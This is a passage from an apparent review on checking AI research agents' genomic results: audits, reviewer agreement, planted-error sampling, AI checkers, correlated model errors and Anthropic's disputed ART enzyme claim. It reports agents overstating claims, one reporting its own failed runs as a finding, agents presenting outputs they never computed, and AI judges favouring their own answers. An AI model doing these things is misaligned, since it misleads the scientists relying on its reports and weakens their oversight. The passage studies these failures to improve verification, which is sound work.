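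Each discovery in a Kosmos report is based on about 25 claims. At the audited error rate, about five of these would be wrong, and if errors were independent, only about one discovery in 300 would have no wrong claims. Many wrong claims will be minor, so the reviewer has to identify the claims that the discovery depends on. The scientists also found that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims. Mitchener and colleagues think it treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones.

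The audit has some weaknesses. Edison, which makes Kosmos, chose three reports it considered representative. A random sample would have been more convincing. When a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the company clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Ordinary readers can't get that clarification. Some statements may also have been marked "refuted" because of a defensible difference in method.

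An outside check of Kosmos appeared the same month. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation by comparing the proposed genes with thousands of random genes or gene sets from the same data. They judged one hypothesis false, one uncertain and one well supported.

The comparison with random genes is a useful and easy check, but two of these verdicts are stated too confidently. The hypothesis judged false was that cell lines with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. The test could not have settled this either way because the data covered only four cell lines. With so few, even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in 12.

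The "well supported" finding was that activity of the gene CDO1 predicts the response of 16 breast cancer cell lines. Its correlation was 0.70, and 0.39% of random genes had a correlation at least that strong, which is equivalent to about 80 of 20,000 genes. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching all the genes for strong correlations, it would have found one about this strong even if no gene truly predicted the response. The auditors also used the same data as Kosmos, so the finding still needs a test in other cell lines.

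The uncertain hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return. The set beat 98% of random gene sets on one measure of prediction but only 63% on another.

Audits with narrower questions give higher scores. Two bioinformaticians with doctoral-level training checked 100 randomly chosen analyses from the ageing study on eight criteria, such as the choice of statistical test and the calculation of the effect. After excluding 101 assessments for inadequate data, Ying and colleagues report that 1,488 of the remaining 1,499 (99.3%) rated the work correct. The 11 errors could be in as many as 11 of the 100 analyses, so the share of analyses with an error could be much higher than 0.7%. None of the criteria covered whether a treatment slows ageing.

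In *Agentic Discovery Transfer Enables Cross-Cancer Discovery at Scale*, Cheng, Shireman and colleagues (2026) describe SMART, which tests whether a published finding about one cancer holds in another. They checked ten cases by hand and found 92–97% of the outputs correct. One of the ten was a positive control in which SMART reanalysed a study's own data, an easier task than the rest. SMART then produced 726 reports in its main application, so nearly all of them have not been checked this way.

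### How much experts agree

An audit's reliability depends on its reviewers, and experts often disagree. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. It is 1 if all the raters give each item the same score.

In *Optimized GENE TARGET framework characterizes barriers to therapeutic development*, five people used a written scale to score 20 gene-disorder pairs as treatment targets. Agreement (ICC) was 0.67 among the three experienced raters and 0.32 between the two less experienced ones. Reaching a reliability of about 0.8 would require averaging the scores of two raters like the experienced ones, or nine like the less experienced ones. These figures are rough because there were so few raters and pairs, and the confidence intervals for the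 two ICCs overlap.

Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked to judge. In *CDTD-Agent*, 30 senior clinicians scored treatment recommendations for one diabetes case without knowing whether an agent, a chatbot or a physician had written them. The ICC for a single clinician's scores ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 across eight aspects of quality, and was highest for whether the Western medical treatment was appropriate. An ICC of 0.045 means that one clinician's score is almost no guide to another's. Reviewers of genomic reports make similar judgements when they rate how plausible or important a finding is, although neither study examined an agent's genomic analysis.

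Tests of agents can hide how often experts disagree. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 research tasks, each of which had to have either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among reviewers in the field. This requirement is reasonable for a test, but laboratories don't choose their open questions based on whether experts agree about the answers, so experts will probably disagree about those questions more often.

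### Too much trust and too little

People may also accept a wrong answer because a computer produced it, which is called automation bias. There is little direct evidence of this in genomics. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, human reviewers accepted most of the agents' reports they read, but they may have done so because each choice looked defensible, and might have accepted similar reports from a human colleague.

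A randomised trial of medical diagnosis suggests that reviewers can also trust a model too little. In the results cited by Corpas and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors with conventional resources had 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored substantially higher than the doctors, so those who could use it would have done better by simply trusting it. The model is old and the task wasn't genomic, but the trial shows that access to a good answer doesn't guarantee that people recognise it. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject correct results as well as wrong ones.

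For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three early users of Claude Science, Anthropic's research toolkit. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute liked its record of where each fact in a literature review came from, but his team had to check the reviews carefully because it made occasional mistakes. He also found it weak at judging the quality of papers and said that AI systems have yet to learn to doubt evidence as scientists do. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, valued that it showed its code and gave reasons for each step. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours, said that early testers had asked for a "replication" button that makes the toolkit review its own output, and that accuracy noticeably improved.

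All three plan to keep using it. Their accounts are impressions, and none reported how many errors they found or what share they caught. Anthropic had also given at least two of them early access. A visible chain of reasons makes errors easier to trace, but it may also make a wrong conclusion more persuasive. Nusrat and Nusrat similarly note that Kosmos's fluent explanations can hide weak evidence.

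### Whether expert judgement can be written down

Corpas and colleagues argue that agents let more people produce an analysis without increasing the number who can judge one. A newcomer can now produce the same report as someone with 20 years' experience of interpreting variants, but won't notice the implausible frequency or missing filter that the expert would. If agents mostly help newcomers, the number of analyses will grow faster than the number of competent reviewers.

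The same article also gives the best reply, which is that experts can write down their procedures and give them to the agent. A biologist who has spent years adjusting a variant-calling method for one population can turn it into a skill for others to use. Laboratory biologists with little coding experience contributed working skills to ClawBio within weeks of its release. In Cheng and colleagues' work, experts reviewed repeated runs of SMART, listed its most common mistakes and added them to many of the agents' instructions so that those agents could check their own work. SMART also builds its scripts from a fixed set of functions, so the reviewer mainly has to check that it called the right function with suitable settings.

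This reply is convincing for errors that experts have already seen. A rule can require at least ten reads from each parent or forbid counting cells as donors, and an agent will apply it consistently across thousands of reports. The reply is less convincing for errors that nobody has listed, or when someone has to decide whether a rule fits an unusual experiment. The GENE TARGET raters all had the same written scale, yet the less experienced pair agreed much less. We also don't know how much the error lists improved SMART, because the audit of ten cases didn't compare it with a version without them.

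Procedures still depend on people who can write and revise them. Those people learned by running analyses and making mistakes, and students may now get less of that practice. Corpas and colleagues say the field has not yet worked out how to train scientists to validate analyses instead of coding them. Lau worries that laboratory heads short of money will use AI in place of new scientists, which would also reduce the number of future reviewers.

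### The reviewing load

If each of the 1,946 agents in the mouse-brain study wrote one report, and each report took 30 minutes to review, one reviewer would need 973 hours, or about 24 weeks of full-time work. The agents finished in 32 minutes, so a laboratory would need about 1,800 reviewers working at once to keep pace with them.

Thirty minutes is also too short for a thorough check, because a reviewer would have 72 seconds for each claim in a report with 25 claims. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis of the kind Kosmos runs. Eight or nine agent runs support each discovery, so an expert could need up to 18 hours to repeat the analyses behind one discovery.

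A laboratory should check every lead that it plans to test or publish. To estimate how often the agents are wrong, it also needs to review a sample of everything they produced. Reviewing only the leads that the agents rank highest would save time, but it would reveal little about errors in the other reports, including real effects that the agents dismissed.

### Designing a sampling audit

The team should first decide whether to count errors by claim or by report, because an error rate of 1% per claim could mean that 22% of reports with 25 claims contain an error. For most purposes, the best unit is the report, and a report fails if it has an error serious enough to change its conclusion or the next experiment. The team should write down examples of such errors before the review starts.

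Software then draws a random sample from the full list of reports, including failed runs and reports of no effect. If reviewers read 60 reports and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%, because a batch with that rate would give 60 clean reports about one time in 20. In a batch of 1,946, that rate would mean about 95 faulty reports. To show that the rate is below 1%, reviewers would have to read about 300 reports without finding a serious error, which would take about 150 hours.

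A second sample should concentrate on reports that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. These include reports with few cells per gene, newly written code, repaired steps, surprising mechanisms or results that changed between runs. This sample finds more errors per hour, but the team must not simply add its results to those of the random sample. Suppose 146 of the 1,946 reports are high-risk, and the reviewers find 15 errors in 73 of them and one error in 60 of the others:

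| Group | Reports | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 146 | 73 | 15 | 30 |
| Other | 1,800 | 60 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 1,946 | 133 | 16 | 60 |

The estimated error rate is 60 out of 1,946, or 3%. Dividing the 16 errors by the 133 reviewed reports would give 12%, which is far too high because the reviewers read half of the high-risk reports and only one in 30 of the others. The estimate for the reports not classed as high-risk, the larger group, is based on a single error, so it is very uncertain.

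Reviewers should not know which sample a report came from, how confident the agent was, or what other reviewers decided. For the most important claims, an analyst can start with only the question and the data, as in the Kosmos audit, and then compare their answer with the agent's. Someone still has to read the code, but that can come later.

*Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* recommends assigning experts independently, fixing the scoring rules in advance and recording disagreements. It also warns against treating expert consensus as automatically true. At least two people should read some of the same reports so that the team can measure their agreement. A simple percentage can overstate this agreement because some of it occurs by chance. If two reviewers each pass 90% of reports at random, they will agree on 82% of them. A statistic called kappa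 corrects for chance agreement. If reviewers with those same pass rates agreed on 90% of reports, their kappa would be only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Planted errors

The 5% limit assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. To find out what share they catch, a colleague can plant errors in copies of reports that have already passed a careful check. These errors could include swapped patient labels, a gene that appears in no output file, a comparison confounded with batch, and a mechanism that the cited paper doesn't support. Cheng and colleagues tested SMART in a similar way by reversing the claims in their summaries of six studies, so that "enriched" became "depleted", and rerunning 15 reports with the reversed summaries. All 15 new reports got one of the two lowest of SMART's four scores. The same reversals could test whether human reviewers notice when a report contradicts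 its own data.

If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors, 60 clean reports are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7% (5% divided by 0.7). The team would need 85 clean reports to bring that limit back to 5%. The catch rate is also uncertain. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 46%, which would raise the limit for 60 clean reports to about 11%.

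The audit should also include reports that the team has good reason to think are correct, to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms. Suppose reviewers fail 10% of the random sample, catch 70% of real errors and wrongly fail 5% of correct reports. The estimated error rate is then about 8% ((10% − 5%) / (70% − 5%)). Correcting only for missed errors would give 14%.

Planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. Errors that are easy to spot, such as misspelled gene names, would make the reviewers look better than they are. Planting too many would do the same, since people who expect an error in every fourth report will read more carefully than usual. It is better to scatter a few through months of ordinary reviewing, tell the reviewers beforehand that some reports will contain planted errors, and report the catch rate separately for each kind of error. The team should list the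 altered copies in a file that reviewers can't see and delete the copies afterwards, so that no invented result reaches a paper.

### When to stop

Before the audit starts, the team should decide how many errors it will allow and what it will do if there are more. Each plan in this table gives a batch with a 5% error rate no more than a 5% chance of passing, if reviewers catch every error:

| Errors allowed | Random reports to review | Hours at 30 minutes each | Chance that a batch with a 1% error rate passes |
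|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 46.5 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 62 | 87% |

The shortest plan would reject a good batch almost half the time. A laboratory looking for early research leads might accept a higher error rate and review fewer reports. If it intends to publish the whole set, the longest plan is probably worth the extra 32 hours.

The team can't switch plans after seeing the results. If it reviews another 34 reports under the second plan whenever it finds one error in the first 59, the probability that a batch with a 5% error rate passes rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

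Some errors should stop the audit at once, even if the plan allows one or two errors. If a report comes from an empty file or uses the wrong genome version, the same fault may affect every report made with the same tool. The team should search the logs for those reports, correct the fault, rerun the analyses and draw a new random sample. The clean reports from the old sample no longer count, because the repair may have changed them or introduced a new error.

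## Using AI systems to check other agents' results

Agents write more reports than people can read, so laboratories also use language models as reviewers. An AI checker is only useful if it catches errors that the first agent missed, and two models often make the same mistakes. There are five main designs:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The agent rereads its own work and corrects it | The misunderstanding behind an error is still there |
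| Separate critic | Another agent inspects the report, code and files | It may accept the first agent's assumptions |
| Rubric grader | A model awards points for items on a list | It can overlook errors that aren't on the list |
| Blind reanalysis | A second agent answers the same question without seeing the first answer | It costs another run, and the second agent often fails |
| Claim check | Software splits the report into claims and looks each one up | Databases don't contain new findings |

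### Self-review and separate critics

In self-review, the agent looks for mistakes in a finished step and revises its code or text. When Liu and colleagues compared the parts of an agent in single-cell analysis, self-review had the largest overall effect on performance, ahead of planning and looking up background knowledge, though the models they tested date from early 2025. Self-review probably helps most with errors that leave a visible sign, such as a crash or an empty file.

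A misunderstanding may leave no such sign. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave agents some of its own work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A similar mistake in genomics would be to report that a gene is inactive in patients when their samples had failed. Rereading such a report is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the report is consistent with the agent's wrong assumption.

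A separate critic agent has its own instructions and lists problems for the first agent to fix. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), Claude Science includes a reviewer agent that inspects outputs while the pipeline runs. It flags incorrect citations, numbers it can't trace and figures that don't match their code, and it corrects errors as it goes. According to the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Science*, the reviewer also tries to flag any claim it can't trace to evidence before the user sees the results. Users can also build their own critics. Jerome Lecoq's team, for example, pairs agents that write parts of a literature review with agents that check the accuracy and citations.

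These functions address mismatches between the report and the output, but a figure that matches its code exactly can still compare patients from one batch with healthy donors from another. Neither description includes the share of errors the reviewer misses. The app runs on the same Claude models as the user's ordinary plan, so the writer and the reviewer may share weaknesses.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured how often an AI checker was wrong when it looked for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). That leaves slightly less than one false alarm per paper, which a reviewer could easily tolerate. But when the researchers planted 90 mistakes, the checker caught only 60%. It did best on formulas (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

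The checker and the human researchers also disagreed about which mistakes mattered. The humans called 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, the checker called 76 substantive, and 62 were on both lists. Someone who followed up only the mistakes the checker called substantive would have missed 24 of the 86 that the humans called substantive.

A critic can also score well by making vague complaints, since a warning about small samples would fit many papers. *FLAWS* (2025) guards against this by testing whether a model can identify and locate an error planted in a paper. It contains 713 pairs of papers and errors, and each error undermines a key claim.

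### Grading against a rubric

A rubric lists what a good analysis should contain, such as the right genome version and a valid statistical test. The grader's scores depend on what it is instructed to reward. BioAgent Bench, for example, instructed its grader to prioritize finishing the pipeline over getting the right result. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of three models, which reduces the effect of one model's biases but not of biases that all three share.

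A model may also favour its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question with authorship hidden. The study compared each answer's rank from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven, so the quality of the answer can't explain the difference. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol).

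Hiding the models' names did not remove the preference. On a subset of 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the rubric also made little difference, with a preference of 1.26 places. Scores and ranks could point in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of five) than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. The judges disagree, but Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished comparing the rankings with those of physicians, so it is not yet clear which judge is right.

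Some apparent self-preference may be due to a lack of ability. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also miss the error in another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. The measured preference then fell by 99% on average on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference on a multiple-choice test. Whether the cause is self-preference or a lack of ability, the model that wrote a report is a poor choice to grade it. If the cause is a lack of ability, another model of similar ability may do no better unless it has evidence that the first one lacked.

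### Repeating the analysis blind

In a blind reanalysis, the second agent receives the question, the raw data and the study's documentation, but not the first agent's code, intermediate files or report. This keeps the first agent's explanation from influencing it. The second agent also has to open the original files, where it may notice a swapped label that a critic reading only the report would miss. An ordinary program can compare the two sets of results, so no model has to decide which report is better.

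The main problem is that the second agent may fail to reproduce a result even when it is right. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agent configurations 93 tasks from published computational papers in 12 research areas. The best one fully reproduced 13 tasks (14%) and scored 59% with partial credit. Together, the ten fully reproduced 22, so other agents sometimes succeeded where the best one failed. Validation was the agents' weakest stage.

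Whether an agent can reproduce a paper also depends on what the original researchers released. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers when it had the code, data and trained model. Without the code, no agent reproduced more than 15%. In *PRBench* (2026), no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish, and agents sometimes reported plausible outputs they had never computed. Agents have also done badly at judging whether a paper can be reproduced. On the social science papers in *REPRO-Bench* (2025), the best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time and an improved one 36.6%.

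A mismatch between two agents is weak evidence that the first one was wrong. Suppose that 80% of the first agent's results are right, and that the second agent reproduces 41% of the right results and 5% of the wrong ones. The chance that a result is right rises from 80% to 97% if the agents agree, and falls only to 71% if they disagree. When they disagree, someone should compare the intermediate files to find the first step at which the analyses differ.

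Agreement between agents is much less informative if they tend to make the same mistakes. If the second agent reproduces 30% of the wrong results instead of 5%, a match raises the chance that the first agent's result is correct from 80% to only 85%.

### Checking each claim against a database

A database can supply evidence that doesn't come from a language model. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the US National Library of Medicine that uses databases to check GPT-4's explanations of gene sets. GPT-4 first names the biological process the genes share and writes a few paragraphs about them. The system then splits this text into claims, such as "these six genes take part in this signalling pathway". For each claim, it searches 18 expert-curated databases by gene name and decides whether the entries support, partly support or refute the claim. It checks and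 revises the process name first, then checks the explanation along with the revised name and writes a corrected version.

On 1,106 gene sets, GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims. It judged 84% of them supported, 1% partly supported and 8% refuted, and reached no clear decision on 7%. Human annotators examined its decisions on 132 claims from ten gene sets and considered 92% correct. The annotators agreed with each other on 94%, so there was little room for a higher score. However, they judged whether each decision followed from the retrieved evidence, so the 92% measures how well GeneAgent read that evidence. A decision could count as correct even if the evidence was wrong or irrelevant. The sample was also unusual, since GeneAgent had refuted 21% of the claims in it, compared with 8% overall.

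The checks led to changes for 703 gene sets, but the process names improved only modestly. For the largest group of gene sets, their average similarity to the reference names was 0.705, up from 0.689 with GPT-4 alone, on a scale where 1 means identical. This measure doesn't cover the explanations, which may have improved more.

Wang and colleagues also blocked any database that contained the reference answers for the gene sets being tested. A laboratory needs a similar precaution, because a database entry may come from the study the agent is analysing.

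GeneAgent made two main kinds of error on the gene sets it named badly. It rejected correct names that its databases didn't cover, and it accepted wrong names after searching an unsuitable database. The first kind is a particular problem for research, since a new gene function won't be in any database yet. Claim checks can also miss omissions. For one set of ribosome genes, GeneAgent chose a name that left out mitochondrial ribosomes.

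Experimental data can test some claims that curated databases can't. *Towards Autonomous Mechanistic Reasoning in Virtual Cells* (Jang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents VCR-Agent, which explains how drugs affect cells as a chain of small steps. For a step in which a drug binds to a protein, a separate program predicts whether the two fit together. For a step in which a gene becomes more active, the system looks for that change in a large set of measurements from drug-treated cells. It removes an explanation if the predicted binding is too weak, and removes genes whose measured activity contradicts the claim. It keeps claims it can't test, so readers need to see which of the remaining claims passed a check.

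### Errors that checkers share

Suppose 100 reports contain a serious error and a checker misses 20 of them. If a second checker also misses 20% and its mistakes are independent, four faulty reports get past both. If it instead misses 70% of the errors that the first one missed, 14 get through. The second checker's overall miss rate could be 20% in both cases, so the laboratory can't tell the two cases apart by testing each checker separately.

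Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)). The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The formula gives these results for two equally good checkers:

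| Each checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.625 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4% |

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 come from the same paper, in which Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false claims. In one part of the study, they read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for mixed pairs. Yet both models accepted a false claim almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). When they read the verdicts another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore matter more than choosing one from another company, as the last row of the table also suggests.

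For written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Half of all the claims in this comparison were false, probably far more than in a typical agent's report, so the figure would normally be lower. Adding more models may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

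Models may share more errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A better checker should miss fewer errors overall, but a second checker may then catch fewer of the errors that the first one missed.

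The laboratory can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking each model, in separate sessions, whether a gene is more active in patients and whether it is *not* more active in patients. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them, and if two models do this, both are wrong on the same question. The method can't detect errors when a model's answers are consistent with each other but wrong.

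### Making an AI check informative

Having a model from another developer check the results is an easy first step that avoids having a model check its own work, but using a different analysis method probably adds more. If the first agent compared gene activity with one statistical program, the second can use another that makes different assumptions. Two valid methods will rarely produce identical gene lists, so the laboratory should decide beforehand what counts as agreement, such as the same direction of effect and overlapping confidence intervals.

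The checker should also have the raw data and the original sample sheet. If it receives only the first agent's cleaned table, it will repeat any mistakes made in the cleaning. It should record its own answer before it sees the first agent's, and it shouldn't be able to look up a published answer online. A critic can still read the first agent's code afterwards to look for faults that will matter for the next dataset, since a blind reanalysis may reach the same result without revealing them.

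Finally, the laboratory should measure misses with planted errors and false alarms with correct reports, as it would for human reviewers, and give all the candidate checkers the same reports. Suppose the first checker misses 10 of 50 planted errors. Candidate A misses eight, including seven that the first checker also missed. Candidate B misses 15, including only three that the first checker also missed. B is less accurate alone but is the better choice for a second checker, because it and the first checker would both miss three errors instead of seven. With so few errors, this difference could be due to chance, so the laboratory should plant more errors of the kinds that the first checker tends to miss.

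These miss rates apply only to the model, instructions and type of analysis tested. If the developer updates the model, the laboratory has to measure the rates again.

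## Deciding when a pattern counts as a discovery

An analysis can pass every check described so far without settling how much its makers may claim. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses. Within a week, biologists were disputing whether the system was new, whether the agents had found it by themselves, and whether it was a discovery at all. The announcement makes several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

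### What the agents did

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) also introduced the company's new biology group and laboratory. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give the scientific details in a technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that a preprint followed on October 11 on bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers that have not been peer reviewed.

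*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AI agents searched for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The team gave the model, Claude Mythos 5, one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions gathered about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them, and filed 19 reports for people to read. Anthropic's announcement rounds the numbers of sessions and gene families to 950 agents and 3,500 candidates, and gives the number of reports as 20.

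An agent made the find when it departed from its planned analysis to read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before it reported the find, it worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether they resembled any known system and looked for earlier papers on them.

Anthropic calls the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It occurs in jumbo phages, which are bacteria-infecting viruses with very large genomes. It has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array in which a unit of about 200 DNA letters repeats 3 to 21 times. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. In CRISPR, the array stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. But ART has none of the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry near their arrays.

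### Grading the claims

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team already knew about the pattern. His account bears on several of the claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Who supplied it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern exists in phage DNA | The sequences themselves; Mestre's statement that his team saw the same repeats | Anthropic; Mestre | Strong |
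| Infected cells copy the array into RNA | RNA data from one phage; laboratory tests | Earlier researchers; Anthropic | Good for one phage |
| The system has a known function | None | Nobody | Not shown, and Anthropic says so |
| It edits genes | A resemblance to other systems | Anthropic | No direct evidence |
| It is new | A literature search | Anthropic | Plausible for published work, doubtful for what specialists knew |
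| The agents found it autonomously | Records of the agents' sessions | Anthropic | Good for the first search, weak for the whole project |

### The pattern and its RNA

The first claim is the easiest to check, because anyone with the sequences can line up the repeats. Several similar 200-letter units in a row are very unlikely to arise by chance. A technical error is more likely than chance, because software that assembles long sequences from short reads can miscount repeated stretches. But that error would more easily change the number of copies than create a false array. Sequencing the phage with long reads would show whether the array is real.

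It is harder to show that the repeats belong with the enzyme. If one in every 10,000 reverse transcriptase genes had an unrelated array beside it, a search of 200,000 would turn up about 20, and each could look like a new system. The best evidence against coincidence is finding the same three parts together in only distantly related phages. A reviewer should check how many separate branches of the phage family tree have all three, and how often similar repeats sit beside other genes in the same phages.

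The evidence that cells copy the array into RNA is also fairly good. Constantin reports that Anthropic's laboratory tests found a set of distinct short RNAs from the array. The team also used other researchers' published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*. In those data, the array accounted for up to 8% of all viral RNA 15 minutes into the infection. The longest arrays have about 4,200 letters (21 units of 200), roughly 2% of a jumbo phage's genome, which has more than 200,000. The RNA was therefore at least four times as abundant as expected from the array's length alone, which makes random background copying an unlikely explanation.

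Recul attributes the infection result, which covers only one phage, to Anthropic's own laboratory. Constantin says it came from published data. If so, the evidence is stronger, because the people who collected the data had no stake in ART and anyone can repeat the calculation.

### Function and gene editing

Anthropic doesn't claim to know what ART does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report's statement that the authors "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active". They also have not shown that the enzyme works on the short RNAs. Anthropic calls ART an "enzyme system" in the announcement's title, but so far it has identified the enzyme only from its sequence.

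A related system illustrates the kind of evidence that a claim about function needs. *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a noncoding RNA* explains how DRT2, a bacterial defence system, works. Its reverse transcriptase binds an RNA encoded next to it. When a phage infects the cell, the enzyme repeatedly copies part of this RNA into DNA. The repeats form a new gene, which encodes a toxic protein that stops the infection but harms the infected cell. The researchers reproduced the copying outside the cell and used cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, to work out how the enzyme makes the repeats.

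ART may work differently. Its repeats are already in the genome, and it belongs to the virus rather than the bacterium under attack. Similar experiments would still help. Researchers could purify the enzyme, test whether it copies the array's RNAs into DNA, and delete it from the phage to see whether infections change.

A claim about gene editing would need still more evidence, because the system would have to find and alter a chosen stretch of DNA. Anthropic argues by analogy that this possibility is worth pursuing, since the few known systems that share ART's features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to run the experiment but a weak basis for a prediction, because there are so few cases and biologists tend to study systems that look useful. Recul reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a "Claude-led discovery" that could turn out to be a new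 way to edit genes. According to Bot Mutiny, he also wrote that its usefulness for biotechnology "(if any)" was not yet clear, but readers are likely to remember the comparison with CRISPR better than this caveat.

### Whether ART is new

Anthropic says Claude appears to have been the first to notice the combination of the reverse transcriptase with the array and the partner gene. The claim to novelty is about that combination, because the DNA sequences were not new and Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Amodei also acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways.

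Mestre disputes this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. According to Bot Mutiny, Mestre first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and he says his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published the finding, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us" know about these systems.

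Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any previously published work describing ART. Mestre says his work was unpublished, so both statements can be true. A literature search can support a claim to have published something first, but not a claim to have noticed it first, because it doesn't cover other people's notebooks and draft theses.

Outsiders can't compare the two findings until Mestre's team releases its drafts or dated files. If he is right, the pattern is more credible because a second group found it, but Anthropic's claim to have noticed it first is weaker.

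An agent's novelty check can also miss earlier work because different groups use different names for the same thing. A search for "array-associated reverse transcriptases" would not find a thesis chapter on jumbotrons. Searching by sequence is safer, comparing the enzyme and the repeats with those in earlier papers and their supplementary files, as well as in theses, conference abstracts and patents. The team should then ask a few specialists whether they have seen the pattern before. Anthropic did have an eminent outsider, Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, review the preprint, and he called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Shipman's remark suggests that calling a few more people who work on these enzymes might have uncovered the problem before the announcement. Specialists may not want to reveal unpublished work to a competitor, so their silence wouldn't prove that a finding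 is new.

### Whether the agents found it alone

Anthropic says Claude made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) accepted that the AI worked mostly on its own and called this a major advance.

According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report divides the work into two phases. The agents first ran the search without human intervention and delivered their reports. The authors then directed the analysis, while Claude wrote and ran the code. The authors' direction of the analysis is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which says the scientists' involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Amodei's version, that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely", fits the technical report better.

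Before the search began, people had also picked the enzyme family and the database and built the software that ran the agents. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

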